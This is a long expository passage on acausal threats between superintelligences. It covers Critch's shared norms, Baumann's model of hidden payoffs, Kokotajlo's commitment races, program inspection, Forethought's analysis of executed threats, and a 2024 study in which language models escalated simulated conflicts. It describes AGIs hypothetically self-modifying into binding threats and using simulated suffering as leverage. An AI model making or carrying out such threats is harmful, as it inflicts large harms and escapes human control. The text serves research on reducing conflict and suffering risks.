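He also proposed that agents in general should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He called this policy an "obvious equilibrium", meaning a stable arrangement that no agent has reason to abandon, but admitted that nobody had proved it formally. According to LessWrong, there was still no proof when its page was written. Nobody had defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, and nobody had shown that the decision theories Yudkowsky favored would give in to blackmail either. The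 page also notes that an agent that can bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a costly threat.

He also suggested in 2010 that a well-designed AI could cancel out whatever people did because of real blackmail. In the illustration, if other agents undid nine-tenths of the benefit the threatener gets from obedience, each obedient target would be worth 1 unit to it instead of 10. The share of targets that had to obey for the threat to be worthwhile would then rise from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2. The other agents would need to know which paperclips resulted from a threat, and they would have to spend their own resources.

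### Critch's case for shared norms

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gives the most optimistic account of how distant agents would treat one another. He thinks people who worry about acausal trade pay too much attention to bargains between two parties, especially the worst ones, such as the basilisk. He expects distant civilizations to behave more like members of a society with shared norms.

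The usual story has civilization A simulating civilization B, which is simulating A, and so on without end. Critch replies that two civilizations can reach an agreement much more cheaply by writing proofs about each other. He cites a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "everyone follows this norm". Each agent adopts the rule that it will follow the norm if it can prove that a proof of *x* would guarantee *x*. The argument then takes six steps:

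1. If *x* is true, then "a proof of *x* guarantees *x*" is true as well.
2. So from any proof of *x* the agents can produce a proof that a proof of *x* guarantees *x*.
3. By the agents' rule, a proof that a proof of *x* guarantees *x* leads to *x*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, a proof of *x* guarantees *x*.
5. Step 4 is now proven, so there is a proof that a proof of *x* guarantees *x*.
6. By step 3, *x* is true, and everyone follows the norm.

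The agents never have to simulate one another, and the reasoning does not go on forever. But the lemma covers only agents that have adopted the rule. It doesn't show that a threatener would adopt the rule, and being able to reason about distant minds with little computation could help a threatener as much as anyone else.

Critch then argues that it is more efficient for a civilization to work out what distant civilizations in general value and produce that than to deal with them one at a time, since many of them will reward it at once. Civilizations can also influence which norms prevail, partly by refusing certain kinds of trade. He expects many of the norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means asking for consent before crossing it. He thinks such norms are likely to be common because very different minds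 can easily recognize boundaries and because living things depend on them. In one of his examples, a distant civilization should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of itself or its artifacts.

The post contains no argument about extortion itself, so readers have to infer its case against acausal threats. A threatener that makes a target build paperclips is using the target's galaxy without its consent, which seems to violate the norm in that example. Harming simulated minds is harder to classify, because the threatener runs them on its own computers and crosses no border. A norm about boundaries would forbid this only if it also protected the simulated minds, who have not consented.

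Yudkowsky's comment about races to commit gives a more direct argument for a norm against threats. He thinks rational agents should strongly oppose anyone who threatens to bring about the opposite of what another agent values, because they wouldn't want to live in a reality where negotiators commonly do this. Distant agents couldn't physically stop a threatener, but they could refuse to trade with it. The threatener with 200 obedient targets makes 1,200 units, so it would give up the policy if it expected to lose more than that in trade. With only 100 obedient targets, it makes 100 units, so a much weaker boycott would be enough.

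The replies to Critch raise several doubts about whether such a norm would hold. A reviewer of his post observes that agents usually treat others well so that they will be treated well in return, and an agent with little to fear has less reason to do this. It is also unclear whom the norm would protect. Advanced civilizations might not think humans advanced enough, or might think humans have broken the norm by how they treat animals and so lost its protection. The reviewer finds it plausible that boundaries are important but says Critch has offered little mathematics to support this. The reviewer also doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is impractical and the known results are hard to extend beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

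Another objection is that most of the parties to acausal dealings could be unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share their makers' values. One reader of the post suggests this could be the case if civilizations like ours usually lose control of the AI they build. Such AIs might care nothing about suffering. They could still want a general norm against threats, since someone could threaten to destroy whatever they do care about, but they would have less reason to want a norm that specifically protects simulated minds.

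A norm against threats might not be enough if only most agents follow it. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum compares Critch's idea with Oesterheld's kind of cooperation, in which agents that try to exploit the arrangement exclude themselves from it. It adds that the choices of agents inclined to defect may be correlated with one another. An agent that wants nothing from the cooperators loses nothing by being excluded. If 99 in 100 superintelligences refrained from making threats, the hundredth could still threaten all the others and carry out the threat against every one that refused. But once too few targets obey, threats no longer benefit any threatener that understands the situation, including those that ignore the norm.

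Critch doesn't claim that norms would solve the problem. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, just as people often break human norms. He also thinks acausal considerations should not dominate most people's thinking about AI safety.

### How much weight to give acausal threats

Critch and Yudkowsky do not write from a suffering-focused position. Suffering-focused researchers have written much more about threats in general than about acausal threats. According to the research agenda on conflict between AI systems, which supplied the revised definition of s-risks, strategic threats by powerful AIs, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This refers to threats against altruistic values, whether or not the two sides can communicate. The agenda covers acausal reasoning in its last part, among open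 questions about the foundations of rational agency. DiGiovanni includes some decision theory research among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

None of these statements gives a probability for an acausal threat, and it remains unsettled whether a rational agent could be susceptible to one. A comment on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) suggests a way to make progress without a superintelligence. A researcher could write, at least in outline, a program for an agent that reasons itself into believing that someone in another possible world is blackmailing it, and then check the reasoning line by line. The agent would need good grounds for believing that the threatener's world exists in the necessary detail, and for letting that world, among the many that might exist, affect what it does.

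## Why agents carry out costly threats

Once a target has refused, punishing it gains the threatener nothing from that target. The threatener may still follow through because it has a reason the target can't see, or because it bound itself to do so before it knew what the target would do. Researchers developed both explanations mainly for agents that can interact, so each needs some adjusting for agents that can't.

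### A reason the target can't see

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threat in two steps. The target first gives in or refuses. If it gives in, it loses the demanded resources, R, and the threatener gains them. If it refuses, the threatener either does nothing, which leaves both at zero, or carries out the threat, in which case the target loses T and the threatener loses C. Baumann assumes that T is larger than both R and C.

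If C is above zero and both sides know it, the threat fails. Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last move, where the threatener prefers 0 to −C and so does nothing. The target foresees this and refuses. Bob could ignore Alice for the same reason if he were sure that pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

Baumann then replaces the fixed loss with θ (theta), the threatener's overall payoff from following through, including effects on its reputation and the reactions of third parties. The threatener knows θ but the target doesn't. The threatener carries out the threat if θ is at least zero. Suppose pressing the button costs Alice $500, but her neighbours would hear about it and their fear of her would bring in $700 later. Her θ is then +$200, and she presses it. If their fear would bring in only $300, her θ is −$200 and she doesn't. Bob hears the same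 threat in both cases, so he can't tell from it whether she will press the button.

Let P be the probability that θ is at least zero. The target loses P × T on average by refusing and R by giving in, so it gives in if R is less than P × T and refuses if R is more. With R = 10, T = 100 and P = 0.05, it loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it refuses. Ninety-five in a hundred such threateners are bluffing, and the other five carry out the threat, even though neither they nor the target made a mistake.

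Now raise the harm to 10,000 and lower the probability to 0.0005.

| | Smaller harm | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| Resources demanded, R | 10 | 10 |
| Harm if the threatener follows through, T | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that it follows through, P | 5% | 0.05% |
| Average loss from refusing, P × T | 5 | 5 |
| Executed threats per 10,000 refusals | 500 | 5 |
| Total harm per 10,000 refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 |

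The target refuses again, and its average loss is the same, but the worst case is a hundred times worse. Executions are also rarer, so someone who watched 1,000 refusals of the larger threat would have about a 61% chance of seeing no executions, and might then conclude that such threats are always bluffs.

Alice's hidden payoff θ depended on her neighbours hearing about the button. A distant target will never hear what a threatener in another galaxy did, but the threatener's θ might still be above zero. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could acquire vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced them in humans, and a vengeful agent would consider punishment worth the resources it uses. The payoff might also come from a commitment, if the threatener designed itself to lose more by breaking its own policy than by spending the computing time.

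### What a target can expect to lose

Under Baumann's rule, a target never expects to lose more, by its own values, than the threatener demands, however large the threatened harm. Baumann does not state this limit, but it follows from the rule. The target refuses only when the chance of execution times the harm (P × T) is less than the demand (R), so its expected loss from refusing is below R. If it gives in, it loses exactly R. The limit also makes the worst executions rare. When the demand is 10 and the harm is 10,000, the target refuses only if the chance of execution is below 1 in 1,000.

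But the rule works only if the target judges P correctly. Suppose the demand is 10, the harm is 10,000, and the target believes P is 0.0005 when it is really 0.02. The target refuses, and its true expected loss is 200, twenty times the demand. This loss grows with the size of the harm, whereas a target that gives in because it overestimates P never loses more than the demand. There is no record of threats between superintelligences from which to estimate P.

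A target may also refuse as a fixed rule, without comparing the loss from giving in (R) with the expected harm from refusing (P × T). If P is 5%, T is 10,000 and R is 10, each refusal leads to an expected harm of 500, while giving in loses 10. The rule is better than giving in only if it prevents more than 49 of every 50 threats that the target would otherwise receive. It might well do so if threateners know about the rule before they choose their policies. The remaining threats would come from agents that didn't know about the rule or didn't believe it, and the limit doesn't apply to those threats.

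The limit also reflects only how bad the target considers the harm. In the smaller threat, where T is 100 and P is 5%, a bystander who gives the same suffering a hundred times more weight would put the average harm from refusing at 500 and would much rather the target gave up 10. DiGiovanni describes moral views on which no increase in other goods can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Someone with such a view might want the target to give up almost anything, unless giving in would invite more threats. This matters to suffering-focused researchers because the target would probably be an AI system with somebody else's values. The simulated minds that would suffer also have no part in the decision.

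Acausal threats weaken the limit further. In Baumann's model, giving in ends the game, but a threatener that can't observe the target might punish it even if it obeys. In the earlier example of two distant superintelligences, refusing was the target's best choice when obeying barely lowered the chance of punishment, but the target still expected to lose 30, three times what the threatener demanded.

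### Why the two sides don't settle

Every execution in Baumann's model wastes something that the two sides could have shared. If θ is 2 and T is 100, for example, both sides would have preferred any payment between 2 and 100 to the execution. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that fighting always involves some loss, so two states would both do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. He argues that an explanation of a war has to show what stopped the leaders who started it from finding a bargain that both sides preferred, not just that the war looked worthwhile to them.

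Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each 20. Each expects to get 50 − 20 = 30 by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

Fearon's main explanation for why states might fight anyway is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose one state may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%, so that it would expect 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting. Its rival thinks there is a 25% chance that the weapon exists. If the rival offers 60, the state will accept either way, and the rival will keep 40. If it offers 30, the state will accept only if it has no weapon. The rival then has a 75% chance of keeping 70 and a 25% chance of a war from which it expects nothing, for an average of 52.5, so the low offer is better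 for it despite the risk of war. Powell (2006) describes the same trade-off and concludes that the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

The state with the weapon could announce it, but a state without one would make the same claim to get the better offer. Threats have the same problem. A threatener with a θ of 2 would accept 10 and leave the target alone, but so would every bluffer. Since the target can't tell them apart, it must pay either everyone who sounds serious or nobody, and in Baumann's example it pays nobody.

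Fearon's other main explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain that one of them would later have a reason to break. He thinks this explains preventive wars. A state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its strength later, so its rival attacks while it still can. Bob has a similar reason not to pay Alice. After he pays her $1,000, she still has the button and can demand another $1,000. If Bob expects her to keep coming back until he has nothing left, paying her is no better than refusing.

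He considers a third possibility, that some disputes can't be divided, such as which of two princes should take a throne. He finds it less convincing because the parties can usually add payments or link the dispute to other issues. A demand for paperclips or computing time is easy to divide, so this explanation has little bearing on the threats described so far.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. It asks when AGIs would fail to avoid conflicts that are costly by human standards. The conflict might not be costly to the AGIs themselves, in the sense that there is no outcome they would all prefer to it. Or the AGIs might be capable enough to fight but not capable enough to avoid fighting. An AGI that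 puts no value on avoiding suffering might lose only some electricity by running suffering minds, even if the conflict is terrible for people. The target would still lose a lot, so there would usually be a deal that both preferred. If they failed to reach it, the cause would have to be something like Fearon's hidden information or a failed commitment.

### Commitment races

The ability to make commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the present situation came about. It calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in rather than retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. When two of them meet, the one that committed first has the advantage, since the other will adjust.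 Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver who wins gains 10, a driver who swerves alone loses 10, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out the wheel, unseen. Throwing out one's own wheel is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average. Keeping it is worth −10*q*, because the driver swerves if the other has no wheel. Throwing it out is better when *q* is below 10%. In the stable result, rational drivers each throw out the wheel 10% of the time, and they crash in one game out of a hundred on average.

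If a crash costs 10,000, the stable rate of throwing out the wheel drops to 0.1%, and the drivers crash once in a million games. Careful drivers' average loss from crashes falls from 1 to 0.01, whereas the careful targets in Baumann's model still lost 5 on average. The danger comes from drivers who haven't noticed that the crash now costs 10,000. If both keep throwing out the wheel 10% of the time, each loses 100 on average.

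Kokotajlo thinks agents in a race are likely to be in this position. They would benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing earlier, when it knows less. "Earlier" here means before an agent has learned about the other's commitments, so two agents that live millions of years apart could still be in a race. He argues that superintelligence may not protect an agent from a disastrous commitment, because the pressure to commit early applies before the agent is wise enough to foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment.

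In his example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war.

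The two standards can clash. For example, agents A and B might divide 100 units of energy when A can use all of it but B can use at most 50.

| | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A claims 66.7 and B claims 50, together more than the available energy. Each sees the other's claim as bullying and has bound itself to punish it, so neither can accept the other's terms, though both would prefer that to fighting. If they had chosen each other's standards, A would have claimed 50 and B 33.3, leaving some energy unclaimed. Each made what Baumann calls a retaliatory threat, in its own defence rather than to extort anything, and carried it out.

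Kokotajlo regards acausal bargaining as an especially dangerous case. An agent that adopts updateless reasoning in effect makes a great many commitments at once, and has an incentive to do so as soon as possible. He also thinks commitments are easier to make credible without communication, because other agents are working out one's thoughts and acting on them, so bluffing is impossible. Yudkowsky's objection to the basilisk assumed nearly the opposite, that a target would hardly ever understand a threatener well enough to rule out a bluff. Which of them is right depends on how accurately a superintelligence can model a mind it has never met. If it can do so only roughly, bluffing remains possible and acausal threats become much less effective. Even then, an agent could overestimate how well others understand it and commit too early.

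Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He adds that people do threaten and fight this way in anarchic conditions, and that AGIs should be less prone to it than people are. In 2019 he described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about. He gives no estimate of how likely a disastrous race is.

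### Agents that can inspect each other

Superintelligences might avoid hidden information and blind commitments by reading one another's programs. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces part of this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer must commit to a choice that depends on what the other side does. The paper also credits Moshe Tennenholtz with introducing "program equilibrium" in 2004. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to it and confesses otherwise. If both players submit it, both stay silent, and neither can do better by submitting something else.

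This solves the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players know all the payoffs, but Baumann's target doesn't know θ. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents with private information who can commit to revealing it conditionally, for example only if the other side won't use it against them. They prove that under certain assumptions such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

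In Baumann's model, no threats would be executed if threateners could prove their θ. The target would pay a threatener that proved its θ was at least zero, since T is larger than R. A threatener that offered no proof would look like a bluffer, and the target could safely refuse. With R = 10 and P = 0.05, the target would pay 10 to one threatener in twenty and lose 0.5 on average, instead of 5.

But the proof would also make it valuable to have a θ above zero. An agent that bound itself to follow through would collect 10 from every target that checked. If all threateners did so, P would rise to 1 and the target would lose 10 every time. The target's best defence would be to prove beforehand that it never pays, so the two sides would again be racing, this time to be the first to prove a commitment. Inspection prevents a disaster if each agent reads the other's program before it commits, but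 not if both have already committed.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligence could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Such an agent can't be bullied, but two of them would commit in ignorance of each other, like drivers in a game of Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. The post soon reported a possibly fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. In the energy example, the overlap is about 17 units out of 100.

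*Boomerang* proposes a waiting period during which commitments don't yet bind. At the end, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. The two AGIs with different standards of fairness could use such a period to discover the clash and back out, but only if both used the protocol. Agents in different galaxies couldn't agree on a protocol or announce their decisions to each other, so each would have to infer that the other had adopted the same one.

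Distance causes the same problem for every method based on inspection, because neither agent can show the other its program. The target can at most estimate how common each kind of threatener is, which gives it a value for P, but it learns nothing about θ in any particular case. The threatener knows equally little about the target. Agents that never meet would therefore face Baumann's problem without DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposed remedy, and could still be under pressure to commit early.

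Even for AI systems that can communicate, these remedies are mostly theoretical. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that mutual transparency between programs had no practical applications yet. They also warn that more capable AI may not fix bargaining failures by default, because the failures come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. Their evidence includes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some form, even though peaceful options were available. The models are now old, and the experiment covered military decisions in general, not binding threats.

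Hammond and colleagues describe the ability to make credible commitments as both useful and dangerous. An AI system that could guarantee it would delete private information would be easier to trust, but ransomware would be more profitable for a criminal who could guarantee to restore victims' files after payment. Their clearest real example of a binding threat is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled its leaders. It was meant to deter an attack, but once triggered it would have left little chance to stop the launch.

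Keeping people in control of high-stakes decisions seems desirable, but it has two difficulties. First, a person who can step in may not do so. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but decided to trust it. Second, human control weakens a threat, because the other side may expect a change of mind. Anyone who wants a threat to be believed therefore has a reason to hand it over to a machine that nobody can stop.

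## How executed threats could outweigh the good in the future

The models so far cover what a threatener and its target stand to gain or lose, but not how much executed threats would matter to the future as a whole, which could also contain a great deal of happiness. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss this question in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. On some of the moral views they consider, spending a small share of resources on executed threats would make the future worse than human extinction, while on others it would hardly matter.

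### Trade and threats between groups

The essay belongs to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series about how good the future will be if humanity survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, and call a future mostly great if it has at least half that future's value. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is morally best, and place more hope in a minority with the right values trading with everyone else.

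For example, most people might be satisfied once the Milky Way has a pleasant and fair society, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took the other galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent AI could help by writing contracts that neither side can break.

Unbreakable commitments would also make threats more believable. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the essay, that groups could bind or modify themselves to produce things other groups regard as bad unless those groups hand over resources. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless he gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether Bob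 gives up the resources or refuses and the animals suffer, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been around.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about such threats because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob, for the same sacrifice, by threatening to create something bad. If Bob thinks a planet of suffering is ten times as bad as a planet of happiness is good, he loses 1 unit of value if Alice refuses to create a happy planet and 10 if she creates a miserable one.

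They say that they have not studied threats in depth, despite the subject's importance, and that little public writing on it exists. Researchers hesitate to publish because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. Their own results are therefore conditional on the assumption that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources.

### How large a share would cancel the good

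A footnote in Forethought's essay gives the example of executed threats using 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst possible threats would lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, 1 from lost happiness and 1 from added suffering. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same threats would make the future worse than nothing.

A formula extends this example to other numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't use it, and it is only an illustration. Let *f* be the share of resources that goes to executed threats, and let *b* be how many times worse a unit of resources makes the future when spent on suffering than it improves the future when spent on good things. If everyone else uses their resources in the best possible way, the future's net value is

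(1 − *f*) − *b* × *f*.

This reaches zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *b*).

| How heavily bads count, *b* | Net value if 1% goes to executed threats | Share that cancels all the good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | about 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | about 1% |

*b* could be high because suffering might deserve more weight than happiness, or because it might take fewer resources to produce. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness, in a world where it takes half the resources to produce, should use a *b* of 10. On the views DiGiovanni describes, where no amount of good makes up for extreme suffering, any executed threat that causes such suffering makes the future bad on balance, however small *f* is.

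The 100 in the footnote is an example, not an estimate. MacAskill gives his own figure elsewhere in the series. In draft work on how to act when unsure which moral view is right, he concludes that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. That weighting alone would put the break-even share between 9% and 20%.

The formula also assumes that everybody except the threateners does as much good as possible, which MacAskill doesn't expect. His best guess, given shortly after a caveat that sets s-risks aside, is that the future will have 5–10% of the value it could have if humanity survives. If the resources not spent on threats achieve only a fraction *q* of what they could, the future's net value becomes *q*(1 − *f*) − *b* × *f*, and the break-even share falls to *q*/(*q* + *b*). That share is about 2.4% if *q* is 0.1 and *b* is 4, and about 0.5% if *q* is 0.05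 and *b* is 10. MacAskill doesn't combine his two estimates in this way, but together they suggest that executed threats could cancel the good in a typical future at a much lower share than the table shows.

This second calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that threateners are extremely efficient at creating suffering while everyone else is poor at creating good. Baumann's ratios give a threatener some reason to be efficient, but the threatener only has to make refusal worse than obedience. If threateners did only a tenth of the harm their resources allowed, the range would rise from 0.5–2.4% to roughly 5–20%.

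Threats can also reduce the good in the future even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. In the formula, this would lower *q* and leave *f* at zero.

### Bounded and unbounded value

So far the calculation has treated value as proportional to resources, so that twice as many happy worlds are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear, and the linear views they take seriously are unbounded, meaning value has no upper limit. Many people find it absurd that these views rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, as far more valuable than a guaranteed good society confined to our solar system. On bounded views, which avoid this result, value approaches a limit, so each additional happy world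 eventually adds almost nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that *n* star systems full of good things are worth *n*/(*n* + 1). One system is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and the 10^22 stars that Moorhouse and MacAskill think our civilization could reach are worth almost exactly 1. A bounded view also needs a rule for combining goods and bads, which can work in two ways.

- *Jointly*: subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the function to what is left.
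- *Separately*: apply the function to the goods and to the bads, then subtract the second result from the first.

Suppose executed threats fill 1% of the stars with suffering, and bads and goods weigh equally. The joint method subtracts 10^20 bad star systems from 9.9 × 10^21 good ones. The remainder is enormous, so the future is worth almost 1. With the separate method, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads almost −1, so the future is worth about 0.

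Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, under the separate method, a civilization that settled all 10^22 stars would fail to be mostly great if just one part in 10^22 of its resources went to bad things. The same share of the world's present wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

The table compares their verdicts with the results of the illustration. "Heavily" means that *b* is 100, and the third column is based on 1% of resources going to executed threats.

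| How the view counts value | Do bads weigh heavily? | Value in the illustration | Moorhouse and MacAskill on a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | No | 0.98 | Uncertain |
| Unbounded | Yes | −0.01 | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, joint | No | Almost 1 | Likely |
| Bounded above, joint | Yes | About −1, or far lower if bads have no limit | Unlikely |
| Bounded above and below, separate | Either | About 0 | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most |
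| Bounded above only, separate | Either | Far below −1 | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |

The verdict in the first row is "uncertain" even though threats remove only 2% of the value. On a linear view, a future is mostly great only if most reachable resources go to very specific uses. Two groups with different linear views would want the same galaxies for different things, so neither would gain much from trade.

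Moorhouse and MacAskill think that combining goods and bads separately is more natural, and they object to the joint method because a tiny change can turn a good future into a bad one. In the illustration with a *b* of 100, a future that spends 0.98% of its resources on executed threats is worth almost 1, but one that spends 1% is worth −1 or less. A small reduction in threats would then either do nothing or make the whole future good, depending on which side of the threshold the future started.

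They also object to limiting how much bads can count. With separate counting, a world near that limit could be improved by adding a small good thing and any amount of further suffering, which seems plainly wrong. That leaves separate counting with no limit on bads as perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, and executed threats do the most damage on that view. DiGiovanni reports that many people hold something like it, thinking that one more miserable life is equally bad however many there already are, while each additional happy life adds less than the one before.

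On that view, the same problem arises even without threats. If one star system of suffering is enough to outweigh 10^22 good ones, a single cruel ruler or careless experiment could do it. If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can be in total, cutting the share of star systems spent on executed threats from 1% to 0.01% would change almost nothing, because 10^18 star systems of suffering would still be close to that limit. If there is no such limit, the same cut would remove 99% of the harm.

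Some bounded views also behave like linear ones. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to affect it, so the simple formula still applies.

### Weighing the views against each other

Nobody knows which of these views is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of them are sensitive to executed threats, and that people should therefore try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. How much sacrifice is justified depends on how one combines views that disagree about the stakes. They discuss how to do this in *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series.

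They consider three views, each with a one-third chance of being right. On all three, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the unbounded view, −1 on a view bounded in both directions, and −10,000 on a view with an upper limit but no lower one. The worst future's average score is therefore −3,334, almost entirely because of the third view, and a 0.03% chance of that future would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

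They then compare two plans. The cautious plan gives a 90% chance of a good society in one solar system, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The scoring above strongly favors the cautious plan and makes the ambitious one far worse than extinction.

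Other methods give different answers. If we rescale the views so that each has about the same amount at stake overall, the two plans are nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. If we instead assume that suffering is equally bad on the unbounded view and on the view with only an upper limit, the ambitious plan wins easily, because a good future is then worth much more on the unbounded view.

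Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because fixing the scores of extinction and the best feasible future makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought, a person using this method would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been. This seems absurd to Moorhouse and MacAskill. A future full of executed threats would be one way for the ambitious plan to go terribly wrong, though their example isn't about threats. Someone who thinks worst cases should dominate such decisions needs a way of combining views that lets them do so without the same flaw.

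### Reasons to expect few executed threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate what share of resources would go to executed threats, but there are several reasons to think it would be tiny. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that reducing the risk of human extinction is good, all things considered. This conclusion requires the good in the future to outweigh the bad on average. One question they consider is what follows from extrapolating the total welfare of all sentient beings on Earth today. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* sets out uncertainties about their thesis in reply.

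DiGiovanni cites them when he concedes that s-risks lack direct evidence and that most agents would have other goals. The point about goals is more convincing for sadism than for threats, since a threatener can have any goal. The lack of direct evidence applies fully to threats, but it also applies to a future with galaxies full of happy people.

MacAskill similarly expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He doesn't put a number on this. A low *q* in the formula already reflects the missed chances.

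The earlier arithmetic with 1,000 targets suggests a limit on *f*. Unless a threatener loses resources overall, it gains at least as much from obedient targets as it spends punishing the others. So for executed threats to use 1% of all resources, extortion would have to transfer at least another 1% to threateners, and more if most of them made a profit. In a world where hardly anyone gives in, executed threats could reach that share only if threateners badly overestimated obedience or punished people for other reasons, such as vengefulness or a commitment made too early.

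*f* also depends on how many agents make threats. If one agent in a hundred makes threats and each spends a tenth of its resources carrying them out, *f* is 0.1%. If *b* is 100, this would reduce the value of an otherwise perfect future by about a tenth.

Law could lower the share further. Most legal systems already forbid threats of violence, and many will not enforce a contract signed under duress. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a law against value-destroying threats would be acceptable to all groups or would last. They note that existing law permits some demands backed by an unwelcome consequence. For example, Bob may ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if this distresses her. Existing law also does much less about people who threaten to withhold large benefits. A law that stopped only threats to cause harm might lead threateners to withhold benefits instead,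 which would be a great improvement for anyone mainly concerned with suffering.

Most published judgements about probability are comparisons with extinction. Sotala and Gloor thought s-risks in general were about as likely as extinction, and DiGiovanni thinks the worst ones are much less likely. Neither comparison is specifically about threats. How much this difference in probability matters depends on *b*. If a future were perfect except that 10% of its resources went to executed threats, then by the formula, at a *b* of 1, the threats would remove a fifth of its value, so such a future would have to be five times as likely as extinction to matter as much. At a *b* of 10 it would have to be about equally likely, and at a *b* of 100 about a tenth as likely. Two people could therefore agree with DiGiovanni about the probabilities and still disagree about whether threats matter more than extinction.

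### Threats between agents that never meet

Moorhouse and MacAskill write about groups within one civilization that can talk to one another and sign contracts, and they mostly imagine the bargaining taking place before people have spread widely through space. They mention in a footnote that some decision theories may make agents more vulnerable to threats, but leave this out of their analysis. Another footnote in the series, about whether a utilitarian would always want more resources, discusses acausal trade but not acausal threats. It suggests that a utilitarian might use resources to trade acausally with civilizations elsewhere, starting with the most valuable partners, so that later resources would achieve less.

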